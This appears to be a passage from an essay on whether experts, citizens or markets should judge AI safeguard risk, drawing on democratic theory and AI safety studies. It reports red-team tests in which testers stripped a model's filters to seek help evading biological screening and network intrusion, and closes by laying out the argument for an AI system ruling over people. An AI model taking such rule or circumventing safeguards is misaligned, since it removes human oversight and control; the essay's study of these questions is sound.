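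However, disagreement among engineers doesn't give other people engineering knowledge. If two engineers disagreed about whether the bridge was stable, the town would want a third opinion or a load test, and a vote in which 60% of residents called it stable would persuade few people to drive across. The minimum wage is a better subject for a vote because many people know something about it from paying or earning wages. Whether the company's safeguards are more like the bridge or the minimum wage depends on who knows how likely they are to fail.

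### Who does better than chance?

On narrow questions about safeguards, AI has testers whose role is something like a town engineer's. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, three weeks before its release. Its testers switched off the separate filters that surround the model and asked for help evading biological screening. An early variant rarely refused, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. Extrapolating from those models would have given the wrong answer. SecureBio reported the problem within days, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.

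A thousand citizens or a thousand AI researchers who based their judgment on the earlier models would probably have made the same mistake, but a few testers with access to the newer model got it right.

Nobody has a comparable test of whether safeguards will prevent a catastrophe over many years while people and AI systems keep looking for ways around them. The closest substitute is asking experts for estimates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from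 any cause, so the answers varied by as much as a factor of two depending on the wording or on who happened to answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a larger gap in its 2022 tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument did not close the gap. This looks like Peter's persisting disagreement, since at least one group is far from the truth and neither could show the other its mistake.

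By 2025 some of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. But both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. On four questions about AI's test results, including that one, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. One such surprise could be chance, but four in the same direction suggest a shared mistake about the speed of progress. The same mistake could affect judgements about safeguards, since people who underestimate next year's models will also underestimate what attackers can do with them.

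The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, which supports giving more weight to people who know the subject. But a majority of either group would have voted no on whether AI would win the medal, and adding more members would have made that result more certain.

No comparable record exists for ordinary citizens. General knowledge might help them, such as knowing that companies in a hurry tend to overstate their preparedness. But a confident, well-written safety report could mislead most of them. So nobody knows whether their average competence on the safeguards is above one half.

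### How well safety researchers agree

Many decisions about AI risk depend on which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well people and AI models judge this. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and had an AI model write 135 experiment proposals. Four researchers independently scored each set of three proposals, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

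Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair's members, who had not taken part in her discussion. Before any discussion, they matched 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

If two judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

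$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 53% would then mean that each judge is right either about 62% or about 38% of the time. The rate alone can't show which, and Goodin noticed the same ambiguity in election results. Shared mistakes make the rate even harder to interpret, because two judges who follow the same bad idea will always agree.

When researchers reported strong confidence after discussion, members of the other pair agreed with them 68% of the time. Averaging a confident researcher's first score with her partner's did not raise agreement, which suggests that exchanging reasons has an effect that averaging opinions does not. But strong confidence was rare, occurring in less than a fifth of the comparisons. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. So discussion seems to have helped researchers mainly by helping them see which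 of their judgements to trust, though the samples are small and even this conclusion is tentative.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On the remaining 92 pairs, other researchers agreed 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the confident researcher 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. One reason is that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though they were instructed not to.

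These figures measure how often experts agree, not how often they are right. Baig and colleagues explain that they used human judgement in place of the truth because some safety questions have no better measure. The researchers judging the proposals had only about six minutes for each, and more time or experience might have raised agreement. Even so, a government that wanted a panel to choose safety research would have trouble showing that its members did better than chance on most choices.

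### Mistakes that experts share

The jury theorem also needs independent errors, and experts on AI safety probably make many of the same ones. The company's own tests supply much of the evidence about its safeguards, so a flaw in those tests could mislead nearly all the experts at once. The ten researchers in the TASTE study came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. Citizens have more varied backgrounds, but most of what they know isn't about safeguards. They may know something about whether the company has misled people before, or how fraudsters would use the model, and their mistakes on those matters may well be more independent than the experts'.

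A shared mistake about safeguards can also be hard to discover. In mathematics, one valid proof is enough to overturn a consensus. Getting past a safeguard likewise proves that it can fail, but nobody can give a comparable proof that it will always hold. Experts who overrate a safeguard may not learn of their mistake until somebody breaks it. They may also go on underrating a safeguard, but this probably only makes them more cautious than necessary.

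### What counts as failure

Hong and Page's model assumes that all the members of a group agree on which of any two proposals is better. This may not hold even on a technical question, where everyone seems to want to know the same probability, because people can mean different things by "failure". Suppose somebody tricks the company's AI model into giving instructions that are already in a public library. One expert counts this as a failure and thinks one will almost certainly occur within a month. Another counts only cases in which somebody gets hurt and estimates a 1% chance, though the two may agree on every fact about the AI model.

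Organisers can solve much of this problem by defining failure before anyone gives an estimate. SecureBio did this by having its testers check only whether the model refused a request. Defining failure is harder for a whole research programme. When Baig and colleagues had an AI model classify 129 disagreements between their researchers, it traced 21% to how people weighed a proposal's importance, feasibility and novelty, and another 23% to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. More evidence could settle the second kind of disagreement but might not settle the first.

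### Changes that look like improvements

The Hong–Page model assumes that no participant makes a proposal worse, but a participant deliberating about AI safeguards can do so while everyone believes the proposal has improved. For example, a member of a citizens' assembly might suggest that an AI company publish all its safety tests so that the public can check them. This sounds more open, but attackers could also learn from the tests which methods the company has already tried and which it hasn't.

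Experts make a subtler version of this mistake when they improve a model until it passes a test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten measurable problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced them significantly. But Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Similarly, the updated GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in SecureBio's test, but that result alone can't show whether it would refuse kinds of requests the test left out.

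Discussion can remove some errors. In the TASTE study, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about earlier work. A partner can quickly correct either problem. Partners will find it much harder to correct a belief they share, such as that a particular test predicts how a model will behave in use.

### Options that nobody listed

A group can vote for the right answer only if it is on the ballot. If a town must choose between two bridge designs and both are unsound, even a perfectly competent electorate will choose an unsound design.

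A vote on whether the company's safeguards are adequate could have the same fault. SecureBio tested versions of one model with every safeguard in place, with the outer filters switched off, and with no biological safeguards. The company's safeguards might be good enough for ordinary users but not if a thief copies the model and runs it without them. Voters could not give that answer on a yes-or-no ballot, however competent they were. This is a more specific version of Porter and Gibbons's complaint that elections seldom offer an option on existential risk.

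Discussion helps here more than anywhere else on this list. Once a tester explains that a stolen model might run without its filters, a citizen can see why theft matters and ask how well the company protects its computers, even if she doesn't know how to test a model. But someone in the room has to know enough to raise the point, and a small panel of similar experts may overlook options too.

### Learning who was right

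Karge's proposal that unreliable voters abstain works because members answer many similar questions and learn how well they did. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tasks in managing AI risk lack such practical feedback. For these tasks, people have to rely on the kind of argument philosophers use, which can go on for centuries.

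The arithmetic of rare events makes this worse. Suppose that a regulator wants to be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure is no more than one in ten thousand for each release of a model. If all she has to go on is a record without failures, the number of releases n she needs satisfies

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n = 0.05$$

which gives about 30,000. No company will release that many models, and the later ones would differ so much from the earlier ones that the record would mean little.

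Testers can quickly make 30,000 attempts to get past a safeguard, but these attempts have to resemble those of real attackers, who learn from what fails. Another approach is to test the model without its safeguards. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked models to break into a simulated company network in which it hadn't deliberately left a way in. Both Astra models succeeded. The result is clear, but because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, it shows how much damage could follow if those safeguards failed, not how likely they are to fail.

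### Can anyone show that a procedure is reliable?

Epistemic democrats usually say they can defend a procedure without first deciding which outcomes are correct. Ingham (2013), in *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy*, asks whether this is possible when people permanently disagree about laws and policies. Hannon quotes his conclusion that any convincing argument of this kind must assume answers to the questions that divide people. For the safeguards, showing that votes tend to be right would require a list of past votes and a way of knowing which were right.

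Hannon thinks the objection fails, and gives three ways to judge a procedure without settling the disputed questions.

The first is calibration, checking a procedure on easier questions and extending the result to harder ones. Estlund suggests checking whether democracies avoid evils that no reasonable person would deny are bad, such as famine and genocide. Hannon adds evidence from outside politics, including the logic puzzle Landemore uses, which people solve far more often in groups than alone.

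TASTE shows what can go wrong with calibration. Safety researchers agreed with one another 77% of the time on the 92 clearest pairs, but only 53% of the time over all their first judgements. Questions that are easy to check also tend to be easy to answer, so a good record on them may be weak evidence of accuracy on the hard ones. Similarly, the two groups in the tournament were about equally accurate on questions that had been resolved, yet their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight. Hannon concedes that people must be careful when they extend results from one field to another, but for an event that has never happened, even a careful person cannot check how far the extension goes wrong.

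His second reply draws on mini-publics. Researchers test members' knowledge before and after a mini-public meets, and ask them to state the arguments on each side. They can also map the arguments members make and check how well evidence supports them. Members usually learn a good deal, and the researchers don't have to say which policy is correct. This works well if the briefing is accurate. But suppose an assembly reads the company's safety report, and members' scores on a quiz about it rise from 30% to 80%. If the report missed a serious weakness, members would have learned its mistake too, and researchers using a quiz based on that report would count this as progress.

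Hannon's third reply is that people can often see whether a decision improved on the status quo even if they can't say which policy was best. He borrows an example from Felix Gerlsbeck, in which people disagree about whether tax cuts or public spending would do more for a slow economy. If growth picks up after either one, the procedure has worked, and the government can revise the policy later. Landemore makes a related distinction between avoiding serious mistakes and finding the best answer, and many epistemic democrats claim only that democracy avoids serious mistakes.

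This modest aim is hard to apply to AI catastrophe, even though everyone agrees that one would be a serious mistake, because people usually recognise such mistakes from their results. If the company weakened its safeguards this year and nothing happened, most people would see no change from the status quo, though the risk might have doubled. And after a catastrophe there may be no chance to revise the policy. The reply works better for frequent harms. If successful frauds using the company's model fell from 500 a month to 200 after an assembly changed the rules, people would have some evidence that the change helped.

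Hannon's replies therefore refute the claim that nobody could ever judge a democratic procedure without assuming the answers, but they don't show that anyone has judged one on rare and irreversible events. Ingham's objection applies equally to experts here, because a panel that has never seen an AI catastrophe has no record of predicting one.

### Questions that suit a wide group

These failures don't by themselves justify epistocracy, because expert panels also share evidence, mistake better test scores for greater safety, miss options and wait years for feedback. Experts have the advantage that they can read a technical report and notice what it leaves out. This matters a great deal when good evidence exists and ordinary readers would misunderstand it, but much less when the evidence is poor. Someone also has to choose the panel. A government that appointed AI experts would get an estimate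 of extinction risk eight times higher than a government that appointed superforecasters, and there is no record of past extinctions with which to choose between them.

The assumptions also hold better for some technical questions than for others:

| Question | Who probably does better than chance | When people learn the answer | Do the assumptions roughly hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone get past this safeguard today? | People who try new approaches with some skill | As soon as an attack works | Yes, for a large and varied group of testers |
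| How are fraudsters using the model? | Victims, police and bank staff, who each know a part | Often within months | Yes, if they pool what they know |
| Can the model break into a certain kind of network? | Whoever runs the test | Within days or weeks | A vote adds nothing, as with the bridge |
| Will AI pass a certain test next year? | Experts perhaps, but they have underestimated progress | After a year | Partly, because forecasters share mistakes |
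| Which safety project is more promising? | Perhaps researchers who are confident after discussion | After years, if ever | Mostly not |
| Will the safeguards prevent a catastrophe for ten years? | Nobody has shown that they do | Perhaps only when it is too late | No |

The search for ways past a safeguard fits Hong and Page's model surprisingly well. Everybody can recognise an attack that works, so the group doesn't have to vote or agree on anything else. A failed attempt does no harm, because the testers can discard it. People who think differently will try different things, and one person with a rare idea can find an attack that a hundred similar experts missed.

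A government could therefore require the company to open its safeguards to thousands of outside testers before the training run and pay them for each weakness they find. Successful attacks would have to stay secret until the company had fixed the weaknesses. If the testers found many weaknesses, there would be strong reason to think the safeguards inadequate. If they found none, the chance of failure would probably be lower than before, but somebody would still have to estimate how much lower. Neither a majority of the testers nor a majority of the public has shown that it can do this well.

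## Giving facts to experts and values to citizens

A citizen who can't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe can still say how large a chance she would accept. The most common answer to the failures described above is therefore to have experts estimate how likely the company's safeguards are to fail, and to have citizens decide what likelihood is acceptable and for whose benefit.

Suppose engineers put the chance of a serious failure within a year at 1 in 1,000. The patient hoping for a new drug would accept up to 1 in 500, while the worker who expects to lose her job would accept no more than 1 in 2,000. An assembly could settle their disagreement about how much risk to accept without voting on the engineers' estimate. This division of labor would also ease Peter's authority dilemma, because a town can trust its engineer about whether a bridge would stand and still vote on whether to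 build it.

### Christiano's division of labour

The philosopher Thomas Christiano developed the best-known version. According to a critical summary on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he thinks a typical citizen can deliberate about the aims of government but would have to master sociology, economics and political science to know the best means. He would therefore have citizens choose the aims and legislators devise the means and carry them out.

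Christiano (2015) argues in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* that this division of labour between citizens and experts gives even the least powerful people more control over their society than direct democracy would, although it gives some people more power than others. If everybody voted directly on everything, control would be more equal, but people would make no use of specialised knowledge and would get little done.

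Christiano defends letting everyone help choose the aims on grounds of equality. People disagree about justice, and limited experience biases each of them. Democracy lets them see that their society treats them as equals even when they lose a vote. Giving the competent extra votes would destroy this, because any standard for identifying them would be partisan. He also denies that a majority has authority to violate basic democratic, liberal or economic rights. It would have no authority, for instance, to clear the way for the company by taking away the right to protest from the company's opponents.

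Citizens still have to know whether the people choosing the means are serving the aims. If voters set a limit of 1 in 2,000 and the company's engineers report 1 in 3,000, few voters can tell whether to believe them. Elsewhere Christiano relies on experts to check one another, and on politicians and advisers who understand part of a subject to check the experts. This works only if some of those experts are independent of the company. People's aims also change as they learn what is possible. A voter who wants both new drugs and secure jobs can't say which matters more to her until somebody explains how much of one she would have to give up for the other.

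### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would replace the experts with a market. He thinks many countries are poor largely because they adopted policies that informed people already knew were bad. In *Futarchy*, he argues that putting those people in charge wouldn't help, because they might serve themselves and would soon no longer be the best informed. Under futarchy, his proposed form of government, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise welfare.

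Suppose the measure is an index of income, health and leisure, and a contract pays one dollar for each point the index reaches in ten years. Traders buy and sell this contract in two markets. Trades in the first count only if the government lets the company train its model, and those in the second only if it refuses. Traders get their money back in the market whose condition fails. If the contract sells for $66 in the first market and $65 in the second, traders expect the training run to raise the index by one point. The government allows the run if that gap is clear enough.

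Hanson points out that betting markets have predicted American elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts. People who know little either stay out or lose money, which works somewhat like Karge's rule that unsure voters abstain. But traders learn the results of elections and printer sales within months, while a bet on a rare disaster might take decades to settle.

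Extinction raises a worse difficulty, because no one would be left to collect on a bet. Suppose every trader thinks the training run has a 2% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise bring the index to 66. If extinction counts as zero, the expected index is 0.98 × 66, or 64.7, which is below the 65 expected without the run. But traders can't use money if they're dead, so they will ignore the risk of extinction and trade at about $66. The market will then approve the run even though it lowers the expected value of the voters' own measure. This objection doesn't apply to ordinary harms such as fraud or unemployment. For those, futarchy is an interesting idea that no country has tried.

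Representatives would also have to turn values into a formula by deciding how many points a year of healthy life or a lost job is worth, and how to measure each. Hanson's *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013) covers thirty-three such design issues. The economist Tyler Cowen would bet against the scheme because he doubts that anyone can separate values from beliefs so easily.

### An assembly before and after

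Some supporters of citizens' assemblies would also divide the work into stages. An assembly would first set out what society values and how much risk it will accept. Specialists would diagnose any technical incident, because that requires speed, specialized knowledge and sometimes secrecy. Officials would respond to emergencies within limits citizens had set in advance. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether officials had acted legitimately.

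This plan handles emergencies better than Cremer and Kemp's popular approval does, because nobody has to convene 150 people during an attack. For example, citizens might let officials shut down a data centre for up to three days if two independent testers report that a model has escaped its controls. The later review would be easy if reviewers checked only whether two testers had reported an escape and whether the shutdown had ended on time.

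The review would be much harder if assembly members had to judge whether the shutdown had been wise. If nothing terrible followed, they couldn't tell whether officials had prevented a disaster or shut down hospitals' computer systems for no reason. Officials who expected such a review might also choose whichever error the public was less likely to notice. The assembly can judge whether officials obeyed its limits, but to judge the decision itself, it needs the same technical estimates it originally lacked.

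### Choosing an AI system's values

The division of labour also applies to how an AI system should behave. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, the philosophers Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum separate the normative problem of deciding which constraints an AI system should follow from the technical problem of making it follow them. They think people often confuse the two when discussing training methods. In constitutional AI, for instance, a developer writes a list of principles and trains a model to follow them. This solves part of the technical problem, but a panel of philosophers or the public could write the list instead.

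Steingrüber and Baum trace the appeal of public input to the difficulty of justifying constraints. Reasonable people disagree about morality, and also about whether it has right answers and how anyone could know them, so they can't justify constraints simply by showing that they are right. Advocates hope that giving affected people a say will provide the justification that moral theory can't.

The jury theorem fits awkwardly with this hope. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that voters are independent and competent, and they also see a possible tension, since the theorem assumes a right answer while the case for public input starts from uncertainty. An advocate of public input can probably resolve this tension by arguing separately for each possibility. If moral questions have right answers, a majority might tend to find them, and if they don't, a fair vote wrongs nobody by failing to find them.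 But the first half of this argument still needs evidence that most people are more often right than wrong about morality, which the theorem can't provide, and it is unclear who could.

They find more promise in the argument that experts who choose an AI system's values may be coercing its users. Suppose your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers think eating meat is wrong. If you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, the developers haven't coerced you, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. But if that assistant has become the standard way to shop, its developers have limited your freedom. This argument gives advocates of public control a reason that doesn't depend on the public being right.

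Defenders of expert choice can answer that people should always have several assistants with different values to choose from. They can also use a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral view by how likely it is to be true. If there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 1 and a 40% chance that it is as bad as −10, its expected value is 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, so the assistant should refuse. Neither answer seems complete to me on logic alone, since somebody still has to choose the 60% and the −10, and people who reject those numbers will feel imposed upon.

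Public input has its own problems. Any vote or discussion needs rules, such as equal votes or inclusive debate, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject those rules before the process starts. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to guide an AI system, and if developers fill in the rest, they impose their own values again. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and suggest combining them, with protection against AI monopolies. For example, the public could list the considerations that matter and experts could add any that were missed, or each group could handle different kinds of case. Steingrüber and Baum leave open how to divide the work.

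### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, let members of the public write a list of principles for a chatbot. They recruited about 1,000 Americans who resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, the program from Taiwan's Uber debate, to cast more than 38,000 votes on some 1,100 statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers kept statements with wide support in both main opinion groups, merged duplicates and rewrote what remained as principles. Roughly half of the ideas matched those in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities.

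The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test of nine social categories, and did about as well as the other model on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from this project to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

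The lower bias is slight evidence that public input can improve a result as well as legitimise it. But one comparison can't show whether the public's values or the researchers' wording of them made the difference. The method also avoided the hardest value questions, because it dropped statements that divided the two groups, such as those about whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights. The remaining statements reflect the thin agreement that Steingrüber and Baum expect. Anthropic decided what to do with the list, so in Ovadya and colleagues' terms the public only gave advice.

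A newer exercise, run by OpenAI in 2025, had much the same limits. The company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to compare answers to sensitive questions, and checked their preferences against its own description of how its models should behave. It changed some passages of that description and declined other suggestions. Neither company asked people how much risk of catastrophe they would accept.

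### How much evidence is enough?

The division of labour assumes that experts can give value-free estimates. Some philosophers doubt this because of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim when the evidence falls short of proof. A juror faces this risk when deciding how much evidence is enough to convict, and has to weigh convicting an innocent person against freeing a guilty one. In *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem*, Cairns explains that scientists also face inductive risk whenever other people will act on what they report.

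The engineers' figure of 1 in 1,000 shows how this happens. If they simulated a year of attacks on the safeguards 3,000 times and the safeguards held every time, they could rule out a yearly chance of failure above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for a record of safe releases. If they demanded more confidence, they would have to report a higher figure.

| Confidence the engineers demand | Chance of failure they report | Patient, who accepts up to 1 in 500 | Worker, who accepts up to 1 in 2,000 |
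|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4,300 | Train | Train |
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | Train | Don't train |
| 99.9% | 1 in 435 | Don't train | Don't train |

The simulations are the same in every row, and so is the risk that the patient and the worker will each accept. Yet the engineers' choice of confidence level can lead both of them to approve the training run or both to reject it. That choice is a value question because it depends on how bad it would be to wrongly call the safeguards adequate, compared with wrongly calling them inadequate.

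Engineers can largely solve this problem by publishing the whole table and letting citizens choose a row. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey similarly argued in the 1950s that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others. But the engineers also decided what the simulated attackers could try, whether a partial leak counted as a failure, and when to stop testing, and the table doesn't show these choices. Each one affects how likely they are to miss a real weakness, and nobody could put every such choice to an assembly.

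### Controlling the definitions

Cairns replies that citizens don't need to make every such choice, because they can control the framework within which experts make them. Cairns starts from the 2009 swine flu outbreak. In 2003 the World Health Organization had described a pandemic as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses. In May 2009 it dropped that condition, and in June it declared a pandemic, though the virus turned out to be mild. Governments had written their response plans around the older meaning. The organisation's head decided to declare the pandemic with advice from a committee of 15 experts, and outsiders still don't know whose values influenced the decision.

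Cairns separates the choice of what should count as a pandemic from the choice of how much evidence officials need before they act. The first involves what Cairns calls ontic risk, the risk in drawing a category one way or another, and the second involves inductive risk. Legislators make the first kind of choice when they define slander, and jurors make the second when they decide whether somebody committed it. Jurors don't consult public opinion, but they can't convict anyone of something the law doesn't cover, so citizens control verdicts indirectly. Similarly, if the public had helped to define "pandemic", officials could have judged the evidence about swine flu by themselves. Cairns makes this claim only about swine flu and leaves open how far it extends.

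For the company, this would mean that citizens, not the testers, decide what counts as a serious failure before testing begins. The company then couldn't narrow the definition until its model passed. This is a gain, and citizens are able to judge which failures are serious.

Democratic control of the definitions isn't enough in the company's case, because the definition of failure stays the same throughout the table and the decision still changes. The comparison with juries suggests a remedy. The law sets jurors' standard of proof, requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials and less in most civil ones. An assembly or legislature could likewise require 99.9% confidence for catastrophic failures and 95% for lesser ones. Engineers would still judge which attacks were realistic, as jurors judge which witnesses to believe, but they would have far less room to decide the outcome.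 Democratic control can therefore be enough if it covers the standard of evidence as well as the definitions, and if somebody independent of the company checks the engineers' remaining choices.

### What a Swiss assembly decided

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland whose members could choose their own questions about AI. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey, 177 volunteered, and a weighted lottery chose 40. Over four days in November 2025, the 40 heard from experts and two members of parliament, picked five issues and wrote 20 proposals.

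The proposals include a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, help for people who become dependent on AI, and a task force against cybercrime. Most are about policy and values, and none contains an estimate of a technical risk. Under Christiano's scheme the members would set only aims, but they also proposed means, including taxes, offices and even an encrypted signature for the label, perhaps using blockchain.

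The members also never said how much risk of a catastrophe they would accept. In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members asked for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself and for an independent body to check that providers follow ethical rules, but they gave no threshold that a regulator could apply. This may be because the organisers asked for proposals, not numbers. To get a threshold, organisers would have to ask an assembly directly how much risk is acceptable and give examples of what different answers would allow.

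The survey also bears on who should supply the estimates. About 57% of respondents had high or very high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Only about a tenth of the people invited responded, so the figures may not hold for the whole region. Still, a gap this wide suggests that many people would doubt a failure rate from the company alone, even if it was correct.

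### Tests with two conditions

Two recent proposals for limiting the most powerful AI include a similar division. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

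Requiring approval from both scientists and the public gives each a veto. If each would wrongly approve an unsafe system 20% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so only 4% of the time. They would also block safe systems more often. If each wrongly refused a safe system 20% of the time, again independently, at least one would refuse it 36% of the time. People who think a mistaken approval could end humanity will find this tradeoff worthwhile. But if the public just believed what the scientists said, the two would make the same mistakes, and the chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system would return to 20%.

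The first condition also contains a value question that nobody has put to the public. Scientists might all agree that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, but whether that counts as "safely" depends on how much risk is tolerable, which is where the patient and the worker differ. The signatories could fix this by having the public set the acceptable chance first, then asking scientists whether the evidence shows the risk is that low.

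OpenAI proposed a different arrangement in November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improved, but they would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the leaders leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

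That is too harsh, since a shared limit could let cautious companies slow down without falling behind. But the proposal leaves the value question to society and provides no institution to answer it. It also leaves open who decides whether safeguards are "sufficient", and a company that judged its own safeguards would be choosing which row of the table applied to it.

The choice of measure matters as much as the definition of a pandemic did. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore stay under the limit while making its models more capable.

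Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studies models that developers publish for anyone to run. It estimates that, among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability rose about 52% as fast as they did among the best models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Citizens who voted for such a cap to stop AI from becoming more capable would have chosen their aim freely but not achieved it. To set a limit that does what they want, they would need someone to tell them which gains in ability perplexity does not measure.

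## If an AI system judges better than any group of people

Citizens who set a limit on AI need someone to tell them whether it does what they want, and one day that might be an AI system. Suppose a government has consulted such a system for twenty years, and the system has been right more often than any ministry, expert panel or citizens' assembly. Epistemic democrats would have to explain why the government should still hold votes on questions that the system answers better.

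*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any person or group. *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions* (Arandjelović) argues for using AI to replace democratic systems with better alternatives.

### The argument for AI rule

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund divides the case for epistocracy into claims about truth, knowledge and authority. Applied to AI, it runs:

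1. At least some political questions have correct answers that do not depend on how anyone decides them.
2. An AI system is more likely to find those answers than any person or group.
3. Whoever is most likely to find the correct answers ought to decide.
4. So the AI system ought to decide those questions.

An epistemic democrat has to accept the claim about truth, because her own view depends on it. That claim may cover value questions, such as how much risk is acceptable, as well as technical ones, such as whether the AI company's safeguards will hold. On Estlund's account, the right answer about justice could be whatever free and equal citizens would agree on after a full discussion. A good enough AI system might predict that agreement better than a hurried election campaign would reveal it.

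The claim about knowledge is harder to establish. AI forecasters already do about as well as the best people on standard questions about world events. But no system has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, and nobody could compile an agreed record on how much risk is acceptable. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2023) disputes on epistemic grounds that rule by algorithms needs only better data and more powerful computers, as people who fear or hope for it often suppose. He may be right about some decisions. But forecasters gave an AI system very little chance of winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025, and one did, so it is risky to defend democracy by relying on what AI will never do.

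Aristotle saw that knowing the most does not by itself justify deciding alone. In Estlund's example, the best performer on a standardised test would still do better by working with the next best few. To justify deciding alone, an AI system therefore has to judge better than every group that includes it, as well as every group of people. Suppose that the system is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, that each citizen is right 60% of the time, and that their errors are all independent. The most reliable voting rule would then give the system's vote about as much weight as seven citizens' votes, and would overrule the system whenever the citizens who disagreed with it outnumbered those who agreed by eight or more. If the citizens had all asked the system and voted as it advised, though, their votes would add nothing.

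Aristotle made an exception for a person so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would gain nothing and lose a lot. He thought that such a person ought to rule. Chess programs have long been that much better than people at choosing moves, and AI systems may become that much better on some technical questions.

Even when citizens know something useful, that may only be a reason to listen to them, not to give them a vote. Estlund points out that a wise elite could follow a public debate and then vote by itself. An AI ruler could do the same on a larger scale, for example by interviewing every scam victim in a country before writing the rules on advertising.

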